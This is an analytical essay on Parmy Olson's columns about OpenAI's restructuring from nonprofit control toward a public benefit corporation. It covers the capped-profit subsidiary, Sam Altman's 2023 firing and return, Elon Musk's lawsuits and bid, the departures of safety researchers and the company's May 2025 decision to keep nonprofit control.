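# Parmy Olson's columns on OpenAI's restructuring toward a for-profit company

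## Parmy Olson and how OpenAI was organised before 2024

Parmy Olson is a technology columnist at Bloomberg Opinion. In 2024 and 2025 she wrote a series of short columns about OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, as it tried to move away from an unusual structure in which a charity controlled the business and investors' profits were capped. The press first reported the restructuring plan in September 2024, and OpenAI completed a revised version in October 2025. The columns also cover Elon Musk's lawsuit against the change and the people who left the company during that period.

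Olson had earlier reported on technology for the Wall Street Journal and Forbes and written a book about the hackers of LulzSec, according to her SXSW London speaker profile, *Parmy Olson*. Her book *Supremacy: AI, ChatGPT and the Race That Will Change the World* came out in September 2024, the same month as the first reports of the restructuring. Roush (2024) reported in *Bloomberg’s Olson wins FT’s Business Book of the Year* that the book won the £30,000 Business Book of the Year award from the Financial Times and the investment firm Schroders that December.

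The book follows two men: Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought. Both set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work, and to use it for the public good. Both also worried about corporate control of AI and designed unusual governance structures to prevent it. Olson argues that the cost of building AI drew both men into partnerships with technology giants seeking profit and growth, and that their humanitarian aims faded. In *The Race for AI Supremacy*, she described this to Hendrix (2024) as a "gravitational pull". DeepMind's leaders spent several years planning to break away from Google and become a "global interest corporation" under an ethics board. They approached Barack Obama and Al Gore for the board, but Google did not let DeepMind leave.

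Olson's argument is about pressure more than bad faith. She told Hendrix that she saw no "real Machiavellian intent" in either man, and that the outcome may always have been inevitable in today's world. Her columns can be harsher. *OpenAI Can't Have It Both Ways With the Money* (Olson, 2025) opens with Altman's "reputation for spin".

### From charity to capped profit

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it wanted to develop digital intelligence in whatever way would do the most good for everyone, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders also wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", a phrase that MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted from OpenAI's website the week of the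 announcement. The announcement now on the site omits "safely".

Legally, the new body was a tax-exempt Delaware non-stock corporation. Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?* explains that it had no owners or shareholders, only a board of directors responsible for making its assets and work serve the public. The April 2020 version of its articles of incorporation states its purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and rules out "the private gain of any person".

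OpenAI was short of money from early on. Its founding donors had committed $1 billion, but the nonprofit raised $130.5 million in donations, according to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter against the restructuring from law professors, economists, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's researchers had also concluded that the biggest advances came from using far more computing power, which would cost billions.

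OpenAI responded in March 2019 by creating a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money and give staff something like start-up shares. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Each investor agreed in advance to cap their returns at a multiple of their investment, which was 100 for the first round. Any returns above the cap would go to the OpenAI nonprofit. In TechCrunch's example at the time, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap after earning $1 billion. If that stake earned $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would receive the last $500 million.

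The multiple varied because OpenAI negotiated it separately with each investor, and OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds. However, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post that collects the evidence, cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged this change when the post appeared.

Very few investments ever return a hundredfold, and critics in 2019 doubted that so high a cap would set OpenAI apart from other AI start-ups. OpenAI replied that with AGI it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff. On that view, most of the value would go to the nonprofit, which had a right to everything above the caps. That right was also nearly all the nonprofit had financially. In a later update, Not for Private Gain used 2023 reporting to put the nonprofit's ordinary stake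 at about 2%, in addition to that right. OpenAI gave up the cap in the restructuring, so the value of the right became a large part of the later dispute.

Microsoft became the main backer, investing $1 billion at first, another $10 billion in 2023 and about $13 billion in all. It accepted terms that few investors of that size normally would. Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot* recounts that OpenAI told investors it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft's profit was capped. Its licence covered OpenAI's present and future technology but not AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide what counted as AGI.

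That board had nonprofit control, which is the main subject of the dispute. Nonprofit control means legal power over the business, above all the power to appoint and remove the people who direct it. It is separate from ownership, since a charity can control a company while owning very little of it, or own a quarter without having any control. OpenAI's investors and employees agreed in writing that the company's duty to its charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold such stakes, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including payouts. Altman presented these arrangements to the US Senate in May 2023 as safeguards that kept OpenAI focused on its mission.

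The board's powers had practical limits. It had no independent source of money on the scale AI research required, it could not make staff stay, and it depended on the chief executive for information about the company. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, made this last point at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure meant to resist investors, but that it worked only if the leadership kept the board informed.

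### What a charity's directors owe

Directors of an ordinary company serve the company and its shareholders, while directors of a charity, which has no shareholders, owe their duty to its stated purpose. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, told the jury that charity directors owe duties of care, loyalty and fidelity to the mission. He said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive are among the board's most important tasks, and that a board may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission.

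The leading Delaware case is Oberly v. Kirby (1991), in which the court held that those who control a charitable foundation have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". The corporation has no legal power to do anything that clearly threatens those goals, even if directors with no personal interest approve it. OpenAI's board could therefore consider what investors and employees wanted, as Not for Private Gain concedes, but only if doing so advanced its charitable purpose.

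OpenAI's purpose is to benefit the public at large, but an ordinary member of the public cannot go to court as a shareholder can. Enforcement falls mainly to two elected officials who act on the public's behalf: the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and of California, where it holds its charitable assets. Olson wrote in 2025 that the board had "a unique fiduciary duty to all people", which is close to the "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity in OpenAI's own charter. The legal duty is narrower than either phrase suggests, because it is owed to a written purpose.

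OpenAI later turned its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI's *Our structure* stresses that a PBC, unlike a conventional corporation, must advance its mission and consider everyone with a stake in the company. The open letter *Not for Private Gain* stresses that directors must also consider shareholders' financial interests, and that only shareholders can sue if they think the balance is wrong. These accounts are compatible, because OpenAI was comparing a PBC with an ordinary company, while its critics were comparing it with a charity.

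The most important comparison for the restructuring is between a PBC and the 2019 subsidiary. The subsidiary was also a for-profit business, but its operating agreement contractually required it to put the charity's mission above everything else, as Not for Private Gain pointed out in a follow-up letter. A PBC's directors have no such duty unless someone writes it in. A charity can still control a PBC through the right to appoint its board, and the attorneys general can then police how the charity uses that right.

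### The firing and return of Sam Altman

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised OpenAI's 2019 structure a week before its hardest test. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reports that he asked a conference in Paris whether people would rather get their technology from a nonprofit or from a company controlled by one man, a dig at Mark Zuckerberg's Meta.

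On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. Three of them were outsiders: McCauley, Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. The fourth was OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, whose support they needed for a majority. The directors also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman, and he quit the company in protest. The board said in a public statement (OpenAI, 2023) that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications".

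Testimony in 2026 gave some of the background to Altman's firing. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported that Sutskever had written the board a memo describing a "consistent pattern of lying", and that Toner described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman denied trying to deceive anyone. The next board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. According to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, the review found that the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.

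In a March 2024 column, published in Gulf News as *Why Musk is right about OpenAI's hypocrisy*, Olson wrote that the board existed to fire Altman if he stopped trying to benefit humanity, and that it did so. The directors' actual complaint was that they could not rely on what he told them, and a board in that position cannot judge whether the mission is safe.

Fortune (2023), citing Bloomberg, reported that by Sunday several senior executives wanted the directors to resign as part of a deal for Altman's return. Late that night Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there, and on Monday about 700 employees threatened to leave OpenAI. Sutskever changed sides and signed a letter calling for Altman's reinstatement. He later testified that he was trying to save the company from destruction.

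Toner said that an OpenAI lawyer had pressed her to resign at once. By her account in Fortune (2023), the lawyer warned that the firing might bring the company down and that she would breach her fiduciary duties by staying. The lawyer was partly right, because directors must protect a charity's assets, and the subsidiary was almost the only asset this charity had. But directors protect those assets to serve the charity's purpose, so the survival of the business could not alone determine whether staying would breach her duties.

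On 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chairman; the economist Larry Summers; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four to keep his seat. The change became formal on 29 November, and in a message OpenAI published that day, Altman thanked D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner for "working with us to come to this solution". Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. Altman regained his own board seat in March 2024.

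Accounts differ on how Toner and McCauley left the board. Fortune (2024) wrote that Toner resigned and The Mendocino Voice that McCauley did, while Ortutay and O'Brien wrote that the two were "ousted". Olson wrote in her column that Altman returned and removed "some of the board members who fired him". He had no power to do that, since by then he was neither a director nor chief executive. Under questioning from his own lawyer in 2026, he said that the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. However, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*, his conditions for returning included the departure of the original board and the vetting of a new one with the approval of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The directors gave up their seats in a settlement, with most of the staff ready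 to walk out. Saying that Altman removed them is legally wrong but fairly accurate about who had more bargaining power. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, Olson (2026) wrote more cautiously that Altman "was reinstated after a staff revolt".

Olson saw the episode as the moment the structure failed. She wrote that bringing Altman back and replacing directors was good for OpenAI's business but "a betrayal of its supposedly benevolent goals". The consumer group Public Citizen made a similar argument in a letter to California's attorney general, saying that a board that loses its place for doing its core job looks like the junior partner. Altman came close to agreeing in a 2024 podcast interview that Musk's lawyer played in court. He said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called that a governance failure.

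One objection to this reading is that the directors handled the firing badly. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written within days, said the board had "botched its role" and warned against blaming nonprofit governance first. WilmerHale's review found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but in a hurry and without a full inquiry, warning key partners or hearing Altman's side. Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of the settlement, oversaw the review, and OpenAI released only a summary. Still, the review's criticisms of the process are specific, and a better-prepared board might have kept more of the staff.

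It would have faced the same imbalance, though. No investor could overrule the directors, but the directors had no hold over the employees, whose stakes depended on the company's success, or over Microsoft, which could offer those employees jobs within two days. The 2019 safeguards carefully covered how directors with a financial interest could vote, but not what would happen if employees walked out.

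## 2024: the columns on Musk's first lawsuit and the plan to end nonprofit control

Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in San Francisco Superior Court at the end of February 2024, three months after the settlement that brought Altman back. Metz and Ghaffary (2024) reported in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* that he sued as a donor to the charity, alleging breach of contract, breach of fiduciary duty and unfair business practices. He wanted the court to stop OpenAI from benefiting Microsoft and Altman personally. His central charge was that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft.

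### The March column

On 1 March, Olson (2024) sided with Musk in *Elon Musk Is Right About OpenAI's Hypocrisy* but distrusted his reasons. Gulf News reprinted the column with light edits, changing "Musk is calling BS" to "Musk says", but kept the argument the same.

Olson began with Musk's motives. She wrote that he was "notoriously thin-skinned", had disparaged Demis Hassabis after failing to buy DeepMind, and had started a rival company after OpenAI turned him down as a buyer. She concluded that readers should take the lawsuit "with a pinch of salt". Her phrase "tried to buy" is imprecise for OpenAI, where Musk had sought control and then a merger with his car company, Tesla. She was more exact in November, when she told Hendrix that Musk had tried to become chief executive and take OpenAI over.

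Olson wrote "He's right" about the charge itself. She said OpenAI had grown more secretive and its structure more convoluted, and Microsoft had become "the clear recipient" of the abundance that Altman had promised to the world. The charge is legally wrong, because Microsoft appointed none of OpenAI's directors, its profit was capped and its licence did not extend to AGI. It can be true only in the "de facto" sense, and the best evidence for that is the weekend in November 2023 when Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and Brockman and the board's position collapsed. Olson mentioned that weekend, but she used it against Altman and left out Microsoft's part.

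Olson added that DeepMind "took a similar road". Its founders wanted to cure cancer and stop climate change, and for years the company promised on its website to "advance science and benefit humanity". By 2024 it was advertising "transformative products" such as Google's Gemini models on its home page. Olson dated DeepMind's sale to Google to 2015, but it happened in January 2014, almost two years before OpenAI existed. The order matters a little because the sale was one of Musk's reasons for starting OpenAI, as Olson herself told Hendrix. The parallel is also limited because DeepMind sold itself outright and only afterwards tried to negotiate some independence, whereas a charity had legal control of OpenAI from the beginning.

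As in her book, she attributed this to the cost of computing power, which she thought was also pushing newer start-ups such as France's Mistral towards the technology giants. She objected partly because people were already using AI in public business (British lawmakers were summarising public feedback with it), and she did not want an "opaque oligopoly" controlling such tools.

Olson proposed a mild remedy. If the lawsuit achieved anything, she wrote, it should force AI companies "to be honest about their intentions as they evolve". That might be enough for an ordinary start-up, but a charity cannot free itself from its purpose by admitting that it now has a different one, and honesty would not reduce the cost of computing.

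### OpenAI's emails

OpenAI (2024) replied on 5 March with a blog post by five of its co-founders: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. They quoted Musk's old emails at length.

By their account, Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million in 2015. Musk thought that sounded "hopeless" beside Google's and Facebook's spending, told them to announce $1 billion, and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. He eventually gave less than $45 million, and other donors gave more than $90 million. In 2017, after the founders realised computing would cost billions of dollars a year, they and Musk agreed that the next step was a for-profit company.

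The talks broke down over who would run the company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. He withheld funding while they argued, and the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries. In February 2018 Musk forwarded an email suggesting that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", and he left OpenAI the same month. That December he wrote to his former colleagues, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

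The founders also answered the complaint about secrecy. In 2016, Sutskever had written to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk had replied "Yup".

In a second post that December, OpenAI (2024) added that Musk had created a public benefit corporation, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., for the purpose in September 2017. Musk's lawyers wrote in a later court filing, which OpenAI quoted to dispute it, that he had insisted any new entity support the nonprofit's mission.

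These emails bear out Olson's suspicion of Musk's motives. They also weaken the "closed-source" half of the charge she endorsed, because Musk had accepted the secrecy in advance, and they make it hard for him to argue that a for-profit arm was in itself a betrayal. But they have little bearing on whether OpenAI was still serving its charitable purpose in 2024, because nothing Musk agreed to in 2016 or 2017 could release the directors from that purpose.

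### The lawyers' view, and the end of the suit

Legal scholars doubted that Musk could get as far as that question. Dana Brakman Reiser, of Brooklyn Law School, thought his claim might or might not be right but that he was "surely the wrong person to bring it". Usually only the attorney general and a charity's own directors can sue over a breach of duty. Donors cannot sue unless the terms of their gift reserve that right, and even then they cannot contest the charity's overall mission. Courts restrict the right to sue because they want to protect charities from draining lawsuits, including suits by competitors hoping to extract something of value, and Musk owned a competitor. Brakman Reiser worried that nobody else would act, because attorneys general are short of money and a case against OpenAI would be expensive and would anger several billionaires.

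Anupam Chander of Georgetown University, writing with Brakman Reiser, found the claim itself weak because OpenAI had made few definite promises. Its 2015 certificate of incorporation said only that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Altman could point to the millions of people using ChatGPT for free, and a nonprofit may sell services to pay for its work. OpenAI might also have kept its most advanced methods secret to keep them out of the wrong hands.

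The economist Luigi Zingales came closest to Olson's position. He argued from incentives and offered no opinion on the law. In his hypothetical example, Musk gives a charity a $50 million building for a free school for orphans, and the charity opens an expensive private nursery in it. Nobody would doubt that Musk had been wronged. Zingales thought OpenAI's case looked less clear only because it is much harder to write binding terms for a future technology than for a school. He argued that if founders could raise their first money as tax-deductible gifts and later turn to profit, donors would stop trusting charities and the public would lose tax revenue. He added that a public benefit corporation would not have prevented this, because its directors may pursue the social goal but shareholders can hardly ever force them to.

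Musk dropped the suit on 11 June 2024 without giving a reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Drops Suit Accusing OpenAI of Marring Founding Mission* (2024). A judge was due to hear OpenAI's request to dismiss the case the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Chooses to Abandon Suit Against OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2024) reports that his lawyers withdrew it "without prejudice", which left him free to sue again. He did so in federal court that August. The state court never ruled on the claims that Olson had called right in March.

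### Who left in 2024

By the time Musk withdrew his lawsuit, OpenAI was losing people it had hired to study the dangers of AGI. Fortune (2024) recounted in May that William Saunders had left early in the year and Daniel Kokotajlo in April, and that OpenAI had reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking information.

The best-known departures came on 14 May. Metz (2024), in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, reported that Sutskever was leaving, and Jan Leike resigned straight afterwards. The two had led the superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Three days later Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into other research.

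Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", but Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported Altman and Brockman's reply that they did not yet know when their models would reach OpenAI's safety bar for release, and that they would accept delays if it took longer.

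Peter Salib, a law professor writing in Lawfare, thought the best explanation for the departures was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Leike's complaint and Kokotajlo's statement that he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly both support this view. Sutskever's exit is poor evidence either way. He had voted to fire Altman six months earlier and had hardly appeared in public since, so he had reasons to leave that were unrelated to the safety budget.

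More evidence came from insiders. In June more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking for whistleblower protections. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quoted the letter's statement that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". In August Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left. Those who had left included Schulman. He and Sutskever were two of the five founders who had signed the reply to Musk in March.

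Saunders (2024) gave the most specific account, in testimony to the US Senate on 17 September. He said that OpenAI's newest system was the first to show steps towards a biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. He said OpenAI had pioneered some of the testing for such dangers but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He added that for long periods hundreds of engineers, including him, could have bypassed the company's access controls. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, also left in October.

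A separate group of departing executives worked on research and products. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, resigned on 25 September. Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice-president of research, announced their exits the same day. Murati said she wanted time for her own exploration. Her resignation coincided with the first reports of the restructuring, but the timing is weak evidence that the plan caused it.

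Olson wrote little about these events in her columns. In a mid-May column, reprinted in the Taipei Times, she discussed GPT-4o, the talking version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had demonstrated the day before Sutskever left. She found its voice "strangely seductive" and asked what would happen when vulnerable people grew attached to it. She suspected that Altman wanted a "more sticky" product because ChatGPT's user growth had stalled. Her complaint resembles Leike's, though she was judging a product from outside and he was describing how OpenAI allocated its computing power. She did not discuss the safety team in that column. In September she mentioned Murati and "two other key executives" but none of the safety researchers, whose stated reasons for leaving would have supported her argument far better.

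### A mission as a recruiting tool

*OpenAI Is Shattering Big Tech's Promises of a Better World* (Olson, 2024), published at the end of September, turned from OpenAI's conduct to how technology companies use noble purposes. Olson opened with a software engineer she met at an industry event, who was looking for a job and wanted his next employer to have a mission. She thought he should be warier.

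Olson argued that a mission has plain commercial advantages. It gives a company a "halo effect" that attracts scientists and engineers, and it appeals to the press, investors and even regulators. Missions suit abstract products such as social media and AI, because companies can attach almost any large promise to them. Growth and profit eventually take priority over the mission, but by then the company has already benefited from it. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told her that Altman "gives people what they want to hear", which in this case was that OpenAI served the public interest.

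Olson's documentary evidence was the 2016 email from Sutskever that OpenAI had published against Musk. In the body of its post, OpenAI ended the quotation after the words about not sharing the science. Olson quoted a later phrase, in which Sutskever said that openness was useful early on "for recruitment purposes". The admission is telling but narrower than she needed, because Sutskever was writing about whether to publish research. A person can publish papers to attract colleagues and still sincerely believe in the purpose he is recruiting them for.

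The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the large technology companies, made a similar argument about the idea of AGI itself, which it called "a marketing and recruitment tool" and a driver of investment and sales. Olson usually describes idealists pulled off course by the need for money, but AI Now thought the prospect of profit had been there from the beginning, in a company that started with seed money from technology billionaires, Amazon and venture capitalists.

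Neither of them dealt with the question of whether employees who joined OpenAI for its mission might hold the company to it. Leike, Kokotajlo and Saunders tried to do so in public, but most of the staff had threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft in 2023, so employees recruited with a mission could not be relied on to protect it.

Olson's historical examples of growth slowly crowding out a company's mission are uneven. Google fits best. It had the motto "don't be evil", then came to dominate search, gathered vast amounts of personal data and sidelined members of its AI ethics teams. Olson gave Facebook's original mission as to "bring the world closer together", but Facebook adopted that wording in 2017, and its earlier aim was to make the world more open and connected. Twitter hardly fits, because Musk gutted its trust and safety teams after a change of owner, when he bought the company.

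All three were ordinary businesses whose missions were slogans that no court would enforce. Olson wrote that technology companies should be more explicit about where they are heading, since "they have a fiduciary duty to their investors after all". At OpenAI, the duty to the mission came before the duty to investors. Olson treated OpenAI as another example of a Silicon Valley habit and passed over what made its case unusual, that somebody could in principle enforce the promise.

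### The plan, and Altman's 7%

On 25 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to turn its main business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit's board would no longer control, remove the cap on investors' profits and give Altman shares for the first time. Olson summarised the plan in one sentence of her column and got two details wrong.

Olson wrote that the nonprofit board "will be shut down". Reuters reported that the nonprofit would continue to exist and would own a minority stake in the new company. OpenAI's spokesperson said as much in the same statement to Reuters from which Olson quoted a line about building AI that benefits everyone. The board stood to lose control of the business, which was a very large loss, and Olson was right to be alarmed by it. But a charity that survives has to be compensated for the control it gives up and for its right to all profits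 above the caps, and somebody has to decide how much, a question that would not arise if the nonprofit were simply closing.

Olson also wrote that Altman might receive as much as 7% of the company, "worth an estimated $6.5 billion". At the $150 billion valuation that the press was then reporting, 7% would have been worth $10.5 billion, so her figure understated his potential gain. The error most likely came from the funding round that OpenAI was negotiating, in which it hoped to raise about $6.5 billion.

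Altman denied the report, telling employees at a company meeting on 26 September that there was no plan to give him a "giant equity stake" and that the claim was "just not true". Bret Taylor, the chairman, said that the board had discussed whether to pay Altman in shares but had not talked about specific figures or made a decision. Neither statement ruled out a smaller grant. Olson did not include either statement, but she noted that Altman had until then said he would not take equity, a position that had helped him present OpenAI as a company meant to benefit everyone.

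### What Olson wanted from regulators

In the September column Olson blamed the gap between missions and conduct partly on a "regulatory vacuum", which she qualified with "for now at least". The European Union's AI Act had come into force the month before, but most of its obligations did not yet apply. She was more hopeful in November, when she told Hendrix that the Act was "quite promising" but vague, and that she expected technical standards to make it more concrete over the next year and a half.

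Olson had little faith in fines, which she called a cost of doing business. She recalled that Facebook's shares rose after a $5 billion fine, which the US Federal Trade Commission imposed in 2019. By her calculation, the six largest technology companies had gained $8 trillion in market value in the two years since ChatGPT came out, so fines of that size had little effect on them. She hoped instead for a breakup of Google, and thought it more likely if European and American authorities pushed for it together.

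Olson thought Altman's enthusiasm for regulation was a tactic. His world tour after ChatGPT's release and his 2023 Senate appearance left officials believing that he wanted rules for his company. She believed he had a habit of engaging early with authority and controversy to "inoculate himself" against later trouble. She recalled that when a senator asked whether he would like to be the regulator himself, Altman answered that he liked his current job.

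These measures all targeted large technology companies in general. In the interview, Olson did not mention the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had direct power over OpenAI's plan.

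## Early 2025: Musk's bid, OpenAI's reversal and the end of the profit cap

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its capped-profit business into a Delaware public benefit corporation with ordinary shares (OpenAI, 2024). The new corporation would "run and control" OpenAI's operations. The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the business for shares in the corporation and hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would be very rich but have no power over how OpenAI built or released AI.

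OpenAI's reason was the cost of computing. In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI. Now it pointed to the hundreds of billions that large companies were investing, and said that investors on that scale needed "conventional equity". It also had two years to complete the change, after which investors who had put in $6.6 billion in October could ask for their money back, according to Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*.

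Ghaffary (2024) reported in *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business* that the company had already been talking to regulators in California and Delaware. Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI two months earlier, saw "red flags". He feared that a well-funded nonprofit on the side would give the business too much freedom to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

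In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to match the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. In a column that the Taipei Times reprinted in February, Olson wrote that R1 had undermined Altman's formula of chips, data and money. She wrote that OpenAI had promised in 2015 to "freely collaborate" and share its patents, but had become "an opaque, money-hungry tech giant" that now faced genuinely open competitors.

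Olson did not discuss the restructuring there, but her argument bears on its main justification, OpenAI's need for capital. If cheap models were catching up, the company might not need so much. Her evidence was thin, as she partly acknowledged: DeepSeek had "reportedly" used a fiftieth of its rivals' computing power, and R1 was still expensive to run. Investors were not persuaded, and in March the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $300 billion.

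### Musk's bid and the March ruling

Musk had sued again in federal court on 5 August 2024. By November his complaint contained 26 claims, and he had added Microsoft as a defendant and his own AI company, xAI, as a plaintiff. He then asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop OpenAI's conversion until a trial.

On 10 February 2025, while the judge was considering that request, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.375 billion for all the nonprofit's assets, including its control of the business and its right to profits above the caps. Altman refused within hours and offered to buy Twitter for a tenth of that amount.

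The bid mattered even though Altman refused it, because OpenAI had to pay the nonprofit a fair price for giving up control. Press reports had put that price at $37.5 billion in October and about $30 billion in January. Musk offered around three times as much and promised to match any higher bid, so the directors would have to explain why they were accepting less. Obsolete noted that buyers usually pay 20% to 30% extra for control, and sometimes as much as 70%. At a $300 billion valuation, control alone would be worth between $60 billion and $210 billion, though percentages from ordinary takeovers are a rough guide to the value of a charity's control over AGI. Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, doubted that anyone could put a price on that control.

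A charity's directors do not have to sell to the highest bidder. OpenAI's directors could reasonably say that selling to Musk would not serve the mission, but they would then find it harder to justify giving up control to other investors for less. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, had told the court in December that she would review whether the directors were meeting their duties and whether the restructuring was entirely fair.

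In her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), issued on 4 March, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California remarked that Musk's bid undermined his own claim that a transfer of OpenAI's assets would cause irreparable harm. She refused the injunction and dismissed some of his claims, including one about self-dealing, because he had no right to bring them.

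Gonzalez Rogers was more sympathetic to Musk's main claim. Musk had given more than $44 million without any written terms, so he had to show that his emails with Altman and Greg Brockman had created a charitable trust. In September 2017 he had told them to "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit" or do something on their own, and Altman had replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" But OpenAI had evidence that Musk himself had considered making it a for-profit. Gonzalez Rogers called the question "a toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction. She added that using the public's money to fund a charity's conversion into a for-profit would cause "significant and irreparable harm", and offered an early trial.

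She also accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that a donor like Musk could sue over a charitable trust. Dana Brakman Reiser had thought Musk was the wrong person to bring such a case. In 2026 a jury found that he had brought the claim too late, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

### The reversal of 5 May

Pressure on the attorneys general grew in April, when more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees, urged them to intervene (Goldman, 2025). In the first *Not for Private Gain* letter, they argued that no price could compensate the public for losing control of a company that might build AGI.

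On 5 May OpenAI reversed its position on control, announcing that the business would still become a PBC but that the nonprofit would control it and be a large shareholder (OpenAI, 2025). Bret Taylor, the chairman, said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. In a letter to employees published with the announcement, Altman wrote that OpenAI would replace the capped-profit structure with "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

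Olson thought Musk was "undeniably a background force" in the decision. According to *OpenAI's big reversal on its planned restructuring* (Oreskovic, 2025), Altman told reporters that the lawsuit had nothing to do with it. The attorneys general are the more likely cause, because either of them could have blocked the plan. But some evidence supports Olson's view. A week after Musk's bid, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to defend against a hostile takeover. Those rights would have been a step towards the control that the nonprofit kept in May.

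### What Olson argued

Olson published *OpenAI Can't Have It Both Ways With the Money* the next day, and Advisor Perspectives carried the full text. She began with the good news in Altman's letter, that a board with a duty to all people would stay in charge, but she thought the real news was the "normal capital structure". She wrote that this almost certainly meant unlimited returns for investors, who "may be cheering the most".

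She illustrated the stakes with the venture capital firm Lightspeed, whose $8 million investment in Snap had grown 250-fold to $2 billion when Snap went public in 2017. OpenAI's backers, she argued, would want the chance of a similar return. Without the cap, the company would be "far more incentivized to maximize profits" and would find it harder to put humanity first. It would have every reason to release AI systems faster and with less care for "safety, security and fairness". She concluded that Altman had "changed the lipstick, but the pig looks the same".

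Olson did not object to OpenAI seeking profit, but she found "something distasteful about pursuing it under the guise of being a nonprofit organization". She had made the same complaint about honesty in March 2024, and it is partly fair. Altman disclosed the change, but he described it as a simplification in a letter that mostly celebrated the nonprofit. He never wrote that investors' returns would become unlimited. However, Olson's word "guise" implies that the nonprofit's control was only for show, and she did not examine what that control would consist of.

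She also treated the end of the cap as the new development, but Reuters had reported it in September 2024 and the December plan already provided for ordinary shares. The only large change in May was that the nonprofit kept control. She was wrong to write that Altman was abandoning a plan to make OpenAI a for-profit company, since its business had been one since 2019.

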